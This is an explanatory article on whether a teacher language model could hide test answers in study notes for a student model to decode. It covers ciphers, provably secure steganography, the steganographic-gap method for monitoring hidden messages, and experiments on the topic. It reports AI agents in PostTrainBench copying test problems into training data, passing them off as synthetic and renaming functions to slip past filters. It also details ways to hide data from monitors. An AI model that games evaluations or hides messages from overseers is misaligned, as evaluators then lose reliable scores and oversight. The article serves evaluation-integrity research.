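# Can language models hide test data in their outputs for student models to decode?

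## How a teacher model could pass test answers to its student

Developers often train one language model, the *student*, on the output of another, usually larger model, the *teacher*. The teacher may write texts, label examples or explain solutions. Training the student to imitate these outputs is called *distillation*. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it to pass the reasoning of its R1 model on to smaller Qwen and Llama models.

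Evaluators then measure the student with *test data*, questions and answers that they have kept out of its training. The score is meaningful only if the answers did not reach the student some other way. Researchers call such a leak contamination, and they often check for it by searching the training data for the wording of the test. A teacher that has seen the test could get around this check by putting the answers into its output in a form that people do not notice. A student able to recover them would score well without having learned the subject.

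Suppose a teacher model has seen the questions and answer key for a test of 500 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. An evaluator asks it for study notes on the subject, gives the notes to a student model, and then gives the student the test. The student scores 40% without the notes and 85% with them. The evaluator might take the gain as a measure of how good the notes are, or the 85% as a measure of how well the student knows the subject. Both interpretations would be wrong if the notes contained the answer key. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, so all 500 answers fit into 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is less than one SMS message holds.

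Researchers have graded texts and teachers by how much they improve a student. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) scores explanations by how much they improve a student model's accuracy at predicting a teacher's answers. The student has the explanations during training but not at test time. *Teach2Eval* (2025) scores a teacher by how much its guidance improves weaker models.

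### Three ways into the student

In the simplest case, the evaluator puts the notes into the student's prompt, next to the question. The student's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change, so the student has to find and decode the answer while responding. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) used a conversational version of this setup in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* A student tries a problem, a teacher comments on the failed attempt, and the student tries again with the comment in its prompt, for up to ten attempts.

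A developer can instead fine-tune the student on the notes, adjusting its weights until it predicts their text well. The notes are then absent at test time, so the student would have to memorize which string goes with question 17, for example, and decode it when the question comes up. That looks harder than reading the string from a prompt. But fine-tuning also picks up statistical patterns across thousands of texts, including ones no reader would spot, so a student may learn something about the answers even if the notes contain no deliberate message.

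*Soft labels* give the student more than text. They are the teacher's full set of probabilities over the possible answers. For some unrelated question about medicine the teacher might give A 70%, B 20%, C 6% and D 4%, where an ordinary label would just be "A". The student trains on all four numbers, and the small ones depend on everything the teacher has learned, which may include the test. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, mixed the two kinds of label in the training loss:

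$$L_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{hard}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{soft}}$$

$L_{\text{hard}}$ is the penalty for missing the correct answer, $L_{\text{soft}}$ is the penalty for departing from the teacher's numbers, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher's numbers get. In one experiment, the teacher trained on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The student, a tiny two-layer network, then trained on the teacher's soft labels for medical exam questions from a different dataset. It scored about 74% on GPQA Diamond, while the same kind of network without the contaminated teacher scored 26%, about what guessing gives.

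Soft labels can leak answers in ordinary training too. *Leaky Students* (2026) describes a recent method in which the student writes an attempt $\hat{y}$ at a question $x$, and the teacher, which has also received the reference answer $r$, supplies its probabilities for each next word. Training then reduces

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, r, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big),$$

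a measure of how far the student's distribution $p_\theta$ for word $t$ lies from the teacher's distribution $q$, given the words before it. No term in this loss asks the student to produce $r$. Yet $r$ has shaped every value of $q$. *DemoPSD* (2026) expresses the leak as a mutual information that stays above zero: even to someone who knows the question and the text so far, the teacher's next word still gives away something about the answer. Sometimes what comes through is a manner. "A teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating," observes *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, and its student learns to skip a stage of reasoning that it will need at test time.

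### ROT-13 by hand

The simplest way to disguise a written answer is with a *cipher*, a rule that makes a message unreadable to those who do not know it. ROT-13 is a cipher without a key. It moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so PARIS becomes CNEVF. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT-13 twice restores the original. An answer key for a multiple-choice test that begins B, D, A, C becomes O, Q, N, P. ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged, so on an arithmetic test the teacher would have to spell out its answers before encoding them, with SEVENTEEN becoming FRIRAGRRA.

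Suppose the answer to question 17 is Paris, and the teacher's notes end a paragraph on French history with "ref. 17-CNEVF", where "CNEVF" is "Paris" with each letter shifted 13 places in the alphabet. A search for "Paris" would not match that string, and a hurried reader would mistake it for a catalogue number.

Exact-match searches of this kind are used in practice, and changes simpler than a cipher can defeat them. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an AI agent gets ten hours to train a small model for a given test, one agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter against contamination from HumanEval, a programming test. The filter dropped any training text that defined a function with one of about 70 names from the test. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into the training data and added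 "_custom" to the function names. The first agent's filter looked for the exact name followed by an opening bracket, so it would have let those copies through.

ROT-13 gives no protection against a suspicious reader, because there are only 25 possible shifts and it is the best known. It is also the shift that language models have seen most often. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4, a leading model of that year, decoded a sample sentence correctly at a shift of 13, but at 12 it wrongly decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. An answer key is very unlikely text, since nothing in O, Q, N helps a reader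 guess the P that follows. The GPT-4 of 2023 would therefore probably have decoded a ciphered word such as CNEVF ("Paris") more reliably than a ciphered row of answer letters.

### Leakage, ciphers, steganography and traces

*Leakage* means any transfer of test answers to the student, open or hidden, intended or not. In an open leak, the notes might read "Question 17: Paris". This can happen because the teacher is trying to help. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutoring, distinguishes passive leakage, which results from ordinary helpfulness or pressure to complete the task, from adversarial leakage, in which a learner pushes the tutor for the answer.

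Anyone who sees CNEVF in the notes can tell that something is odd, even if they don't know what it means. *Steganography* hides the message itself. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as communicating "in a way that hides the existence of the communication". Encryption, by contrast, is easy to detect but difficult to break, according to Communications of the ACM. ROT-13 is easy to detect and easy to break. The ordinary-looking text around a hidden message is called the *cover text*, and the message is called the *payload*.

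*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) describes several schemes that would suit the study notes. One encodes a symbol in the line breaks after each sentence, and others use the width of the gaps between words, capitalisation, or bold and italics. With four agreed spacings between sentences, one for each answer option, 500 sentences of accurate French history could carry the whole key. If each word instead carries a mark that is only on or off, each answer takes two words and the key takes 1,000. A teacher could also combine methods by encrypting the key and then hiding the result in the spacing. Formally, how well such a message is hidden depends on how hard it is to distinguish the text that carries it from text with no hidden message.

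A teacher could pass on test answers through an unintended statistical trace, without encoding a message. Training on a test slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities in everything it writes, and a student that trains on enough of that writing may absorb part of the shift. Researchers call it *subliminal learning* when a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher on GPQA, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained students on 3,000 of them. One small student, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 26.3% to 29.8% on GPQA Diamond, but a student whose teacher had never trained on the test also rose, to 28.3%. This is weak evidence that number sequences can carry test answers, because the difference between the two students is only 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198,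 and most of the study's results rest on a single training run.

### What has to hold

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full scenario, in which a teacher model has the test, deliberately hides the answers in its outputs, and the student scores higher as a result. For this to happen, the teacher needs access to the test, a reason to pass on the answers, and the ability to encode them. The student must be able to decode them, and inspection must fail to detect them. Different kinds of studies provide evidence about each of these conditions.

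The condition that evaluators control most directly is the teacher's access to the test. *TeachBench* (2026) gives its teacher only the points of knowledge behind each question and some example problems, never the question itself, and Teach2Eval withholds the answer choices. Cupiał and colleagues compared teachers given nothing extra with teachers given the final answer or a full solution. Keeping the test out of the prompt is not enough if the teacher has already trained on it. *Training on the Test Model* (2024) found that, for models that rank search results, students' scores rose even when test data made up less than 0.1% of the teacher's training examples. Establishing access therefore requires a record of what the teacher trained on and which files it opened. Such records can reveal unexpected access to test data. BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, has a public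 portion labeled "train" that actually contains the evaluation data, and Rank and colleagues caught an agent using it for three of the four small models it had to train.

A reason can come from an instruction, a reward or an accident. Instructions are the usual choice in experiments, because they show what a model can do, but they say little about what it would do unasked. On reward, the best evidence is training in which the teacher's pay depends on the student. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, showed a teacher both question and solution, had it write an explanation, and rewarded it according to the probability the student then gave to the solution. They saw at once that an explanation which merely repeats the solution would score well. So they subtracted a penalty:

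$$r = r^{\mathrm{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $r^{\mathrm{SS}}$ is the reward for the student's grasp of the solution, and $r^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a penalty that grows where the teacher's word probabilities given the solution differ from the student's given only the question. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts. A bare CNEVF should incur a large penalty, since any student would assign it a low probability, but a code spread over many individually plausible word choices should incur a much smaller one.

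PostTrainBench shows that an incentive to raise scores can lead agents to cheat without any special training to do so. The agent acts as the teacher, selecting and writing the data to raise the student's score. The rules forbade using test data, but a judge model flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents, including 12 by Claude Opus 4.6 in 84 runs. Some agents had passed test questions off as "synthetic" examples. When *BAITBENCH* (2026) removed the explicit bans from the same benchmark, agents in some runs trained the student on the test set. All of this leakage was open or only lightly disguised. These cases are evidence about agents' motive and access, but they don't show whether an agent would hide test data in a code.

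The relevant studies of encoding give a model a message and a cover text, then count how much of the message a decoder recovers. In experiments by Schulz and colleagues, models readily learned to hide values that the prompt supplied, but mostly failed to carry out a new computation within the disguised text. Passing on test answers is the easier of these two tasks, because a teacher with the answer key has nothing left to compute.

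To decode a hidden answer, the student must be capable enough and must know the convention, which it could get from its prompt, learn in earlier training or guess. *All Code, No Thought* tested up to ten models on 28 ciphers and found that accuracy on mathematics problems can drop significantly when models reason in ciphered text. This limits hidden reasoning much more than it limits looking up an answer. Statistical traces require no decoding skill because the student picks them up through training. Evidence for them has to come from distillation experiments that use a clean teacher as the control.

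Finally, the best way to test inspection is to have one person plant a message and another try to find it, either by reading the text or by looking inside the model. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a model to reason in ROT-13 and then tried to recover the reasoning from its internal activations alone. Audits of natural output provide weaker evidence. Cupiał and colleagues gave a judge model the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's reply, and it found leaks in no more than 5% of replies for any teacher. The judge can count only the leaks it recognises, so this figure is little evidence about whether answers are hidden in line breaks.

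## What theory says about hiding information in text

The theory of hidden messages grew out of a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons told in 1983, in which two prisoners want to plan an escape but can exchange only messages that the warden reads. In the version in *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002), the warden puts both prisoners in solitary confinement if he detects any encrypted messages or codes. Because he can punish them for a ciphered letter without being able to read it, even an unbreakable cipher doesn't help them, and they need letters that look ordinary.

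Study notes passed from a teacher model to a student model fit this story, with the evaluator as the warden. The evaluator has an advantage over the warden, because the evaluator also sees how well the student does on the test afterwards.

### When a message counts as hidden

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin turned "looks ordinary" into a number. Suppose the warden knows how likely every possible text is when nobody is hiding anything. Call this distribution $P_C$, for cover text, and let $P_S$ be the distribution of the texts that carry messages. Cachin measured the difference between the two by their relative entropy:

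$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\ln\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible texts $x$. A scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure if $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly secure if $D$ is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical.

If a text is equally likely to carry a message or not, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the warden's chance of guessing correctly to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. That limit is 55% at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 50%, the same as chance, at $\varepsilon = 0$. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* says that under perfect security, no statistical test can reliably detect the message.

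A code in the spacing between sentences does badly by this measure. If ordinary notes always have one space after a sentence, and the coded notes use four spacings equally often, each sentence adds $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, to the relative entropy. Over 500 sentences, the total is about 693.

Cachin's warden can run any test at all, however long it takes. Hopper and colleagues gave the warden limited computing time and described his task as a game. He first draws as many samples of ordinary text as he likes. He then submits messages of his own choosing to a box, which either hides them in text or ignores them and returns ordinary text of the same length. Finally he says which kind of box he has. His advantage is

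$$\mathrm{Adv}(W) = \big|\Pr[W \text{ says "coded"} \mid \text{coded}] - \Pr[W \text{ says "coded"} \mid \text{ordinary}]\big|.$$

A scheme is secure if no warden can gain an advantage above some small $\varepsilon$ within the time limit. The warden may know the whole method but not the key.

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure schemes of this kind exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. The proof also requires the text to be varied enough that no single continuation has a probability of one half or more at any step. The sender must also be able to repeatedly draw independent continuations of the same text. Hopper and colleagues call this repeated sampling the weakest point of their constructions, since a person may not be able to write the same email several times independently. A language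 model can do so easily, which makes its text a more convenient cover than human writing.

ROT-13 fails both definitions. Strings like CNEVF appear in all notes that pass on answers in ROT-13 but almost never in ordinary notes on French history, so the relative entropy is very large. The warden with limited computing time needs only a word list. He shifts each word that isn't on the list by 13 places and says "coded" if the result is on it, as when CNEVF becomes PARIS. This takes a fraction of a second and rarely goes wrong, so his advantage is close to 1. A stronger cipher would stop him from reading the answer, but a string of random letters would be just as out of place in the notes as CNEVF.

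Encrypting the data before hiding it is still useful, because well-encrypted bits look random, and a language model's output already depends on random-looking numbers.

### How the choice of words can carry bits

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the notes have reached "The Revolution", and the model gives "began" a probability of 1/2 and "opened" and "erupted" 1/4 each. The software normally uses a random number to choose among them, but a sender who controls the software could use the hidden message instead.

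Suppose the next bit of the encrypted message is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sender writes "began" for a 0 and picks at random, with equal probability, between "opened" and "erupted" for a 1. The joint probabilities are as follows:

| Message bit | "began" | "opened" | "erupted" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

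The bottom row matches the model's own probabilities exactly. Someone without the key sees "began" half the time, just as they would if there were no message. A receiver who can recompute the same probabilities knows that "erupted" means 1.

Mathematicians call such a table a coupling, meaning a joint distribution whose row and column totals are two distributions fixed in advance. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that a scheme is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message and the cover text. A coupling gives perfect security because its column totals equal the cover text's probabilities, so the text, averaged over all messages, has exactly the cover text's distribution. Conversely, if a scheme produces exactly that distribution, the table of how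 often each message goes with each text is a coupling.

Perfect security by itself does not get a message across. A sender who ignored the bit and picked a word at random would also be using a coupling, and would be perfectly secure, but the receiver would learn nothing. What the receiver learns is the mutual information between the encrypted message $X$ and the text $S$:

$$I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) - H(X,S)$$

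Here $H$ stands for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The message fixes $H(X)$ and the cover text fixes $H(S)$, so the receiver learns most when the joint entropy $H(X,S)$ is as small as possible. In the table above, $H(X)$ is 1 and both $H(S)$ and $H(X,S)$ are 1.5, so the word carries 1 bit. If the sender ignores the message, $H(X,S)$ rises to 2.5 and the word carries 0 bits. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a perfectly secure scheme carries the most information exactly when it comes from a *minimum-entropy coupling*, which makes $H(X,S)$ as small as possible.

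Real probabilities are rarely so convenient. Suppose one word has a probability of 90% and its only alternative 10%. To keep those proportions, the sender has to write the likely word for every 0 and also for four out of five 1s. The receiver then knows the bit was 1 if the alternative appears, but can't be sure of the bit if the likely word does. On average the word carries only about 0.11 bits, although its entropy is 0.47 bits. The sender can get closer to 0.47 by making each word depend on a longer block of the message, so that the receiver can rule out some of the possible blocks with each word.

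Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested a method of this kind with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and with models that generate speech and images. They sent random 80-bit messages and compared their method with three earlier ones. The relative entropy between ordinary output and output carrying a message was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while for the earlier methods it was generally many orders of magnitude larger. With blocks of 20 bits, their method also fitted more of the message into each token of realistic output than the others did. But larger blocks took longer to code. Coding took about a tenth as long as running the model with 10-bit blocks, and about ten times as long with 20-bit blocks.

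Later papers on rival methods criticise this method's efficiency, but their criticisms don't affect the two theorems. Computing an exact minimum-entropy coupling is NP-hard, so no efficient way to do it is known. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) objects that the best approximations can miss the optimum by up to one bit, a loss that recurs throughout the text. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) criticises the method for bit errors and for slow computation over a full vocabulary. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found fewer than one error per million bits at the setting they used, and could lower the rate further by sending more text.

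### What the proof assumes

The two theorems apply only if the sender and receiver share a secret key in advance and both know the exact distribution of the cover text, which in practice means running the same model on the same preceding words. The warden must also be able to read the text but not alter it, so that it reaches the receiver unchanged.

The need for a common distribution is a serious obstacle because the student, usually a smaller model, assigns different probabilities to the next word than the teacher does. Even with the key, the student could not recover the hidden bits from the teacher's words unless it could reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Rewording the notes would make decoding even harder, since changing one word changes the probabilities of all the words after it.

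Other schemes rely on weaker assumptions. Backes and Cachin, in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, describe schemes in which the sender needs only the receiver's public key, so the two need not share a secret. In the construction of Hopper and colleagues, the sender must be able to sample cover text but doesn't need a table of its probabilities. In *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), Boris and Daniil Ryabko achieve perfect security without knowing the cover text's distribution, provided that each symbol depends on only a limited number of earlier ones and the sender knows that number. This condition fits study notes poorly because ordinary prose has long-range dependence.

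### How much text an answer key needs

The answer key for the 500-question test takes at most 1,000 bits, and fewer if, for example, C is correct more often than the other options. Under perfect security, the text cannot carry more bits than its own entropy. If each token has about one bit of entropy given the words before it, the notes need at least

$$n \ge \frac{1000 \text{ bits}}{1 \text{ bit per token}} = 1000 \text{ tokens},$$

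or roughly 750 English words. An answer key for the whole test could therefore fit into about two pages. The limit is achievable in theory: in the Ryabkos' construction, the rate of hidden bits approaches the entropy of the source as the text gets longer.

In practice a token usually carries less. Names, dates and set phrases leave almost no choice, and this kind of scheme can carry nothing if the software always picks the most likely token. Some secure methods also use only part of the entropy. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* describes one whose rate cannot exceed the *min-entropy*, which depends only on the most likely token. For the word whose most likely choice has a 90% probability, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the min-entropy is 0.15. If every token were this predictable, the answer key would need about 2,100 tokens at the theoretical limit and about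 6,600 with this method. Error correction requires more tokens, and can double the length of the message in the construction of Hopper and colleagues, which puts one bit into each block of text.

But the student may not need the whole key. If it received 400 of the 500 answers and guessed the rest, it would get about 425 right, or 85%. Those 400 answers take only 800 bits. Even on the pessimistic figures, the notes would be about ten pages long, so lack of space is unlikely to stop a teacher from hiding an answer key.

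A language model might lack the skill to hide data this way on its own. In the GPT-2 experiments, GPT-2 only supplied probabilities. A separate program built the couplings, chose the tokens and later decoded them. A teacher model that writes notes in the usual way does not control the random draw that picks each token. To get a particular word into the text, it would have to push that word's probability close to 1. It would also have to work out, inside its own computation, which word the message calls for, while keeping track of its place in the answer key and applying the secret key. The theorems show what a suitable program can do with a model's probabilities, but they are not evidence that a model can do the same unaided.

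These theoretical results limit what an evaluator can conclude from reading the notes. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical detection may have little value within Cachin's model, because a perfectly secure scheme leaves nothing to detect. A language model working unaided would probably use a cruder code that leaves traces. But to recognise those traces, an evaluator has to know what the notes would have looked like without a message, and there is seldom a trustworthy sample of the language model's text to compare them with.

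### Measuring hidden messages by their effect

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such a sample by comparing what different readers can do with the text. If the notes contain a code, a reader who knows the code should gain more from them than an equally able reader who, like the warden in the prison story, does not know it.

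Their starting point is *usable information*, an idea from Xu and colleagues (2020). Encrypting an answer key may leave all its information in place in the usual mathematical sense, but makes it useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Usable information counts only what a given reader can exploit. In the version that Anwar and colleagues use, it is a gain in score:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y \mid X) = U_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

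For the study notes, $X$ is a test question, $Y$ is the correct answer and $Z$ is the notes. $\mathcal V$ is the set of strategies the reader can use, given its ability and any keys it has. $U_{\mathcal V}$ is the best average score that any of those strategies achieves. The reader has the notes in the first term but not in the second. The difference is never negative, because the reader can always ignore the notes.

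Merely processing a text can increase its usable information. Decoding CNEVF into PARIS adds no information in the usual sense, because the first string determines the second, but it helps a reader who cannot decode ROT-13.

Anwar and colleagues compare two readers. The Receiver may know the code, and in the study-notes example it is the student. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between their gains:

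$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$$

Dividing by the Receiver's gain yields the normalised gap, the share of the Receiver's benefit that the Sentinel cannot get:

$$\tilde\Delta = \frac{I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

Suppose the notes raise the student's test score from 40% to 75% and the Sentinel's from 40% to 50%. The student gains 35 points and the Sentinel gains 10, so the gap is 25 points and the normalised gap is 25/35, or about 0.71. On this account, the 10 points that both readers gain come from material that anyone can use, such as clear explanations, and the student's other 25 points may come from a code.

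Cachin's definition is a special case. If the task is to tell message-bearing text from ordinary text, and the Receiver can always do so, the normalised gap equals $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the best statistical test can separate the two. Under perfect security TV is 0, so the normalised gap is 1.

On other tasks, the two approaches can give different results. By the older definitions, a short message is generally easier to hide than a long one. The steganographic gap depends on how useful the message is, so a single bit can produce a large gap if a decision depends on it. An invisible watermark that identifies the teacher's developer would produce no gap on a history test, however many bits it contained.

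### Experiments with the gap

Anwar and colleagues think current models are only beginning to develop steganographic abilities, so they simulated hidden reasoning in several ways and checked whether the gap behaved as expected. In these experiments, a model usually wrote reasoning and then acted as the Receiver of its own text.

The first experiment used the ROT-13 cipher. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning for problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. As the Receiver, it then answered each problem with its unencoded reasoning in the prompt. The Sentinel got the same reasoning, but with the numbers spelled out and a random share of the words in ROT-13. Both had to answer without further reasoning.

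The Receiver's accuracy rose by about 59 percentage points, from 32% without the reasoning to about 91% with it. The researchers tested two Sentinels, the same 14-billion-parameter model and a related 3-billion-parameter one. Their gains and the resulting gaps, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Words in ROT-13 | Gain, 14B Sentinel | Gap | Gain, 3B Sentinel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | −1 | 78 | −19 |
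| 25% | 53 | 5 | 61 | −3 |
| 50% | 35 | 24 | 34 | 25 |
| All | 0 | 59 | 0 | 59 |

With the 14B Sentinel, the gap rises smoothly from about zero to its maximum, as hoped. But the researchers gave the Receiver the plain text, so it never had to decode anything. The experiment therefore tests the measure and provides no evidence that a model can communicate in ROT-13.

The next experiment used codes that the Receiver did read. The researchers trained three copies of the 3-billion-parameter model to track a series of coin flips. One reasoned in plain words. Another, as instructed, wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. With the four-word model as Receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel was the plain model, 0.29 when it was the two-word model, and about zero when it was an identical copy of the Receiver. With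 the two-word model as Receiver and the plain model as Sentinel, the gap was 0.70.

In two of these pairings the Sentinel lacked two code words, yet the gaps were 0.29 and 0.70. Counting unfamiliar words would not have predicted this difference. A model that already knows "Sun" and "Moon" can apparently get some information from "East" and "West" too.

The results with a harder cipher are less convincing. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters with other pairs. The model had to solve programming problems while inserting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a secret input triggers. The Receiver and the Sentinels then had to recover the secret input from the ciphered reasoning. With GPT-5 as Sentinel, the normalised gap rose from 0.32 after 2,000 training examples to 0.65 after 5,000 and 1.00 after 6,000. Anwar and colleagues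 conclude that the gap grows as the Receiver gets better at hiding its reasoning.

The figures behind the last step suggest otherwise. Between 5,000 and 6,000 examples, the Receiver's own gain fell from 87 points to 24, so it became much worse at reading its cipher. The plain gap shrank from 56 points to 24. The normalised gap reached 1.00 only because GPT-5 recovered nothing, and the researchers found that GPT-5 models often returned empty replies to ciphered text, perhaps because of their safety training. At 5,000 examples, a GPT-4.1 without the cipher training recovered the secret in 80% of cases, against 87% for the Receiver. The cipher left numbers unchanged, which may have helped the untrained model, although the researchers had removed every case in which the secret appeared word for word.

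A further experiment tested a code that anyone can read. A model summarised loan applications and then decided each one from its summary. In the training data, applicants of one nationality always got the loan and those of another never did. The researchers trained the model to leave nationality out of the summary but to write in a positive or negative tone depending on it. Given the summaries, the trained model and an untrained Sentinel each predicted about 88% of the decisions correctly, and the Sentinel gained more from the summaries than the Receiver did. There was no positive gap, because any capable model can recognise a negative tone.

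In the experiment closest to the study notes case, the researchers taught a larger Qwen model six separate codes for nationality, again in loan summaries. One code used capital or lower-case headings, another used "employment" or "job", and a third used active or passive sentences. Writing and reading took place in separate runs, so all the information had to pass through the text. The trained readers decided correctly every time. The Sentinel, trained on ordinary summaries, scored between 48% and 74%, and the financial details allowed about 70% at most. The gaps ranged from 27 to 52 points, so the measure detected all six codes. However, the researchers had planted simple codes and knew which decision to test, advantages that an evaluator with suspicious study notes has to a lesser degree.

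### Where the gap can mislead

A large gap can appear even when there is no coded message, as an example from Anwar and colleagues shows. A fair coin determines whether $Y$ is 0 or 1, and both readers see $Y$ plus random noise. The Receiver guesses 1 whenever the number it sees is above one half, and is right about 69% of the time. The Sentinel is too simple to use the number, so it always guesses 1 and is right half the time. The 19-point gap arises entirely because only the Receiver can use the number.

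Study notes with no answers or hidden code can produce the same gap, because two models with equal starting scores may not learn equally well from the same text. Suppose the notes clearly explain a method of integration. A student with a good grounding in algebra follows the explanation and goes from 40% to 75%. A Sentinel with a weaker grounding also starts at 40%, but got different questions right. It understands little of the explanation and reaches only 50%. The gap is 25 points and the normalised gap is 0.71, as in the example with a code.

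Anwar and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a result shows the Sentinel was unsuitable. They recommend trying several Sentinels of different ability, because a gap that persists against very capable ones is better evidence of a code. An evaluator could also give both models notes on the same subject from a teacher that has never seen the test. If the student gained 33 points from those notes and the Sentinel gained 11, their difference in ability would account for 22 of the 25 points.

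The test can also miss a hidden code. In the ROT-13 experiment, the 3B Sentinel gained 19 points more than the Receiver from plain text, because it started from a much lower score and had more room to improve. A code that raised the Receiver's score by 10 points would not have produced a positive gap.

The measured gap also depends on how much reasoning and help the Sentinel gets. The definition uses the best score a reader could achieve, but the experiments measured how models performed with a particular prompt. A Sentinel that must answer at once may fail on a cipher it could solve with time to think, and in the coin-flip task the gap shrank as the researchers made the Sentinel reason for longer. In one of the six loan codes, the Sentinel had done badly mainly because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style. When the researchers had it rewrite them in its own style first, its accuracy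 rose from 48% to 65%, which cut the gap from 52 points to about 35. Paraphrasing is only one possible aid, and an evaluator cannot know in advance which one will help.

For test data, the most serious problem may be that a gap of zero does not rule out leakage. If the notes contain the line "Question 17: Paris", the student and the Sentinel both gain from it, and the gap is zero. The same is true of "CNEVF" if the Sentinel recognises ROT-13. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, such notes are not steganographic, since an outsider can read them, but the student's score still doesn't measure what it has learned. An evaluator therefore has to check both the gap and the Sentinel's gain. If a few pages of notes raise the score of a model that knows no secret code from 40% to 90%, the notes probably contain the answers in some form.

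The gap between the Receiver and the Sentinel also depends on the task. When the researchers put every word of the GSM8K reasoning into ROT-13 but left the numbers as digits, the Sentinel solved 90% of the problems, against 91% for the Receiver, because it could pick the answer out of the digits. They then asked whether the same reasoning contained a sentence about being under evaluation, which they had planted in about half the cases. On that question the gap was 45 points. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of tasks, some message produces no gap on those tasks but does produce one on another task, so no finite set is enough to catch everything.

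An evaluator of study notes is in a better position than this theorem might suggest, because the task that matters is the test itself. But the check has to use the actual test questions. If it uses fresh questions on the same subject, hidden answers to the real ones help neither reader, and the gap is zero. The check also has to match the conditions of the real test. Anwar and colleagues construct a message that is useless without one further piece of information, so an audit without it detects nothing. For instance, the notes might contain answer letters shifted by a number that appears only in the real test's instructions. To catch that, the evaluator would have to give both models those instructions along with the questions.

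## Whether models can write and read hidden messages when asked

A teacher model can pass on an answer key in code only if it can write the code and the student model can read it. To measure these abilities, researchers give a model an encoding rule and either a message to encode or a coded text to decode, then count how often the result is right.

### Plain ciphers

A person who can decode one sentence of ROT-13 can decode any other, because the procedure is the same for every letter. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues suspected that language models would be less consistent. The models learn by predicting the next word of Internet text, so they should do better when the correct answer is likely text.

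To test this, McCoy and colleagues made three sets of sentences. The first came from an online news service and included "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they had a language model replace some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled all the words in those sentences except the first and last, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Shifting the letters takes about the same amount of work in all three sets, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the sentences in the first set and 13% of those in the third.

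Bayes' rule suggests why:

$$P(\text{original} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{original})\,P(\text{original})$$

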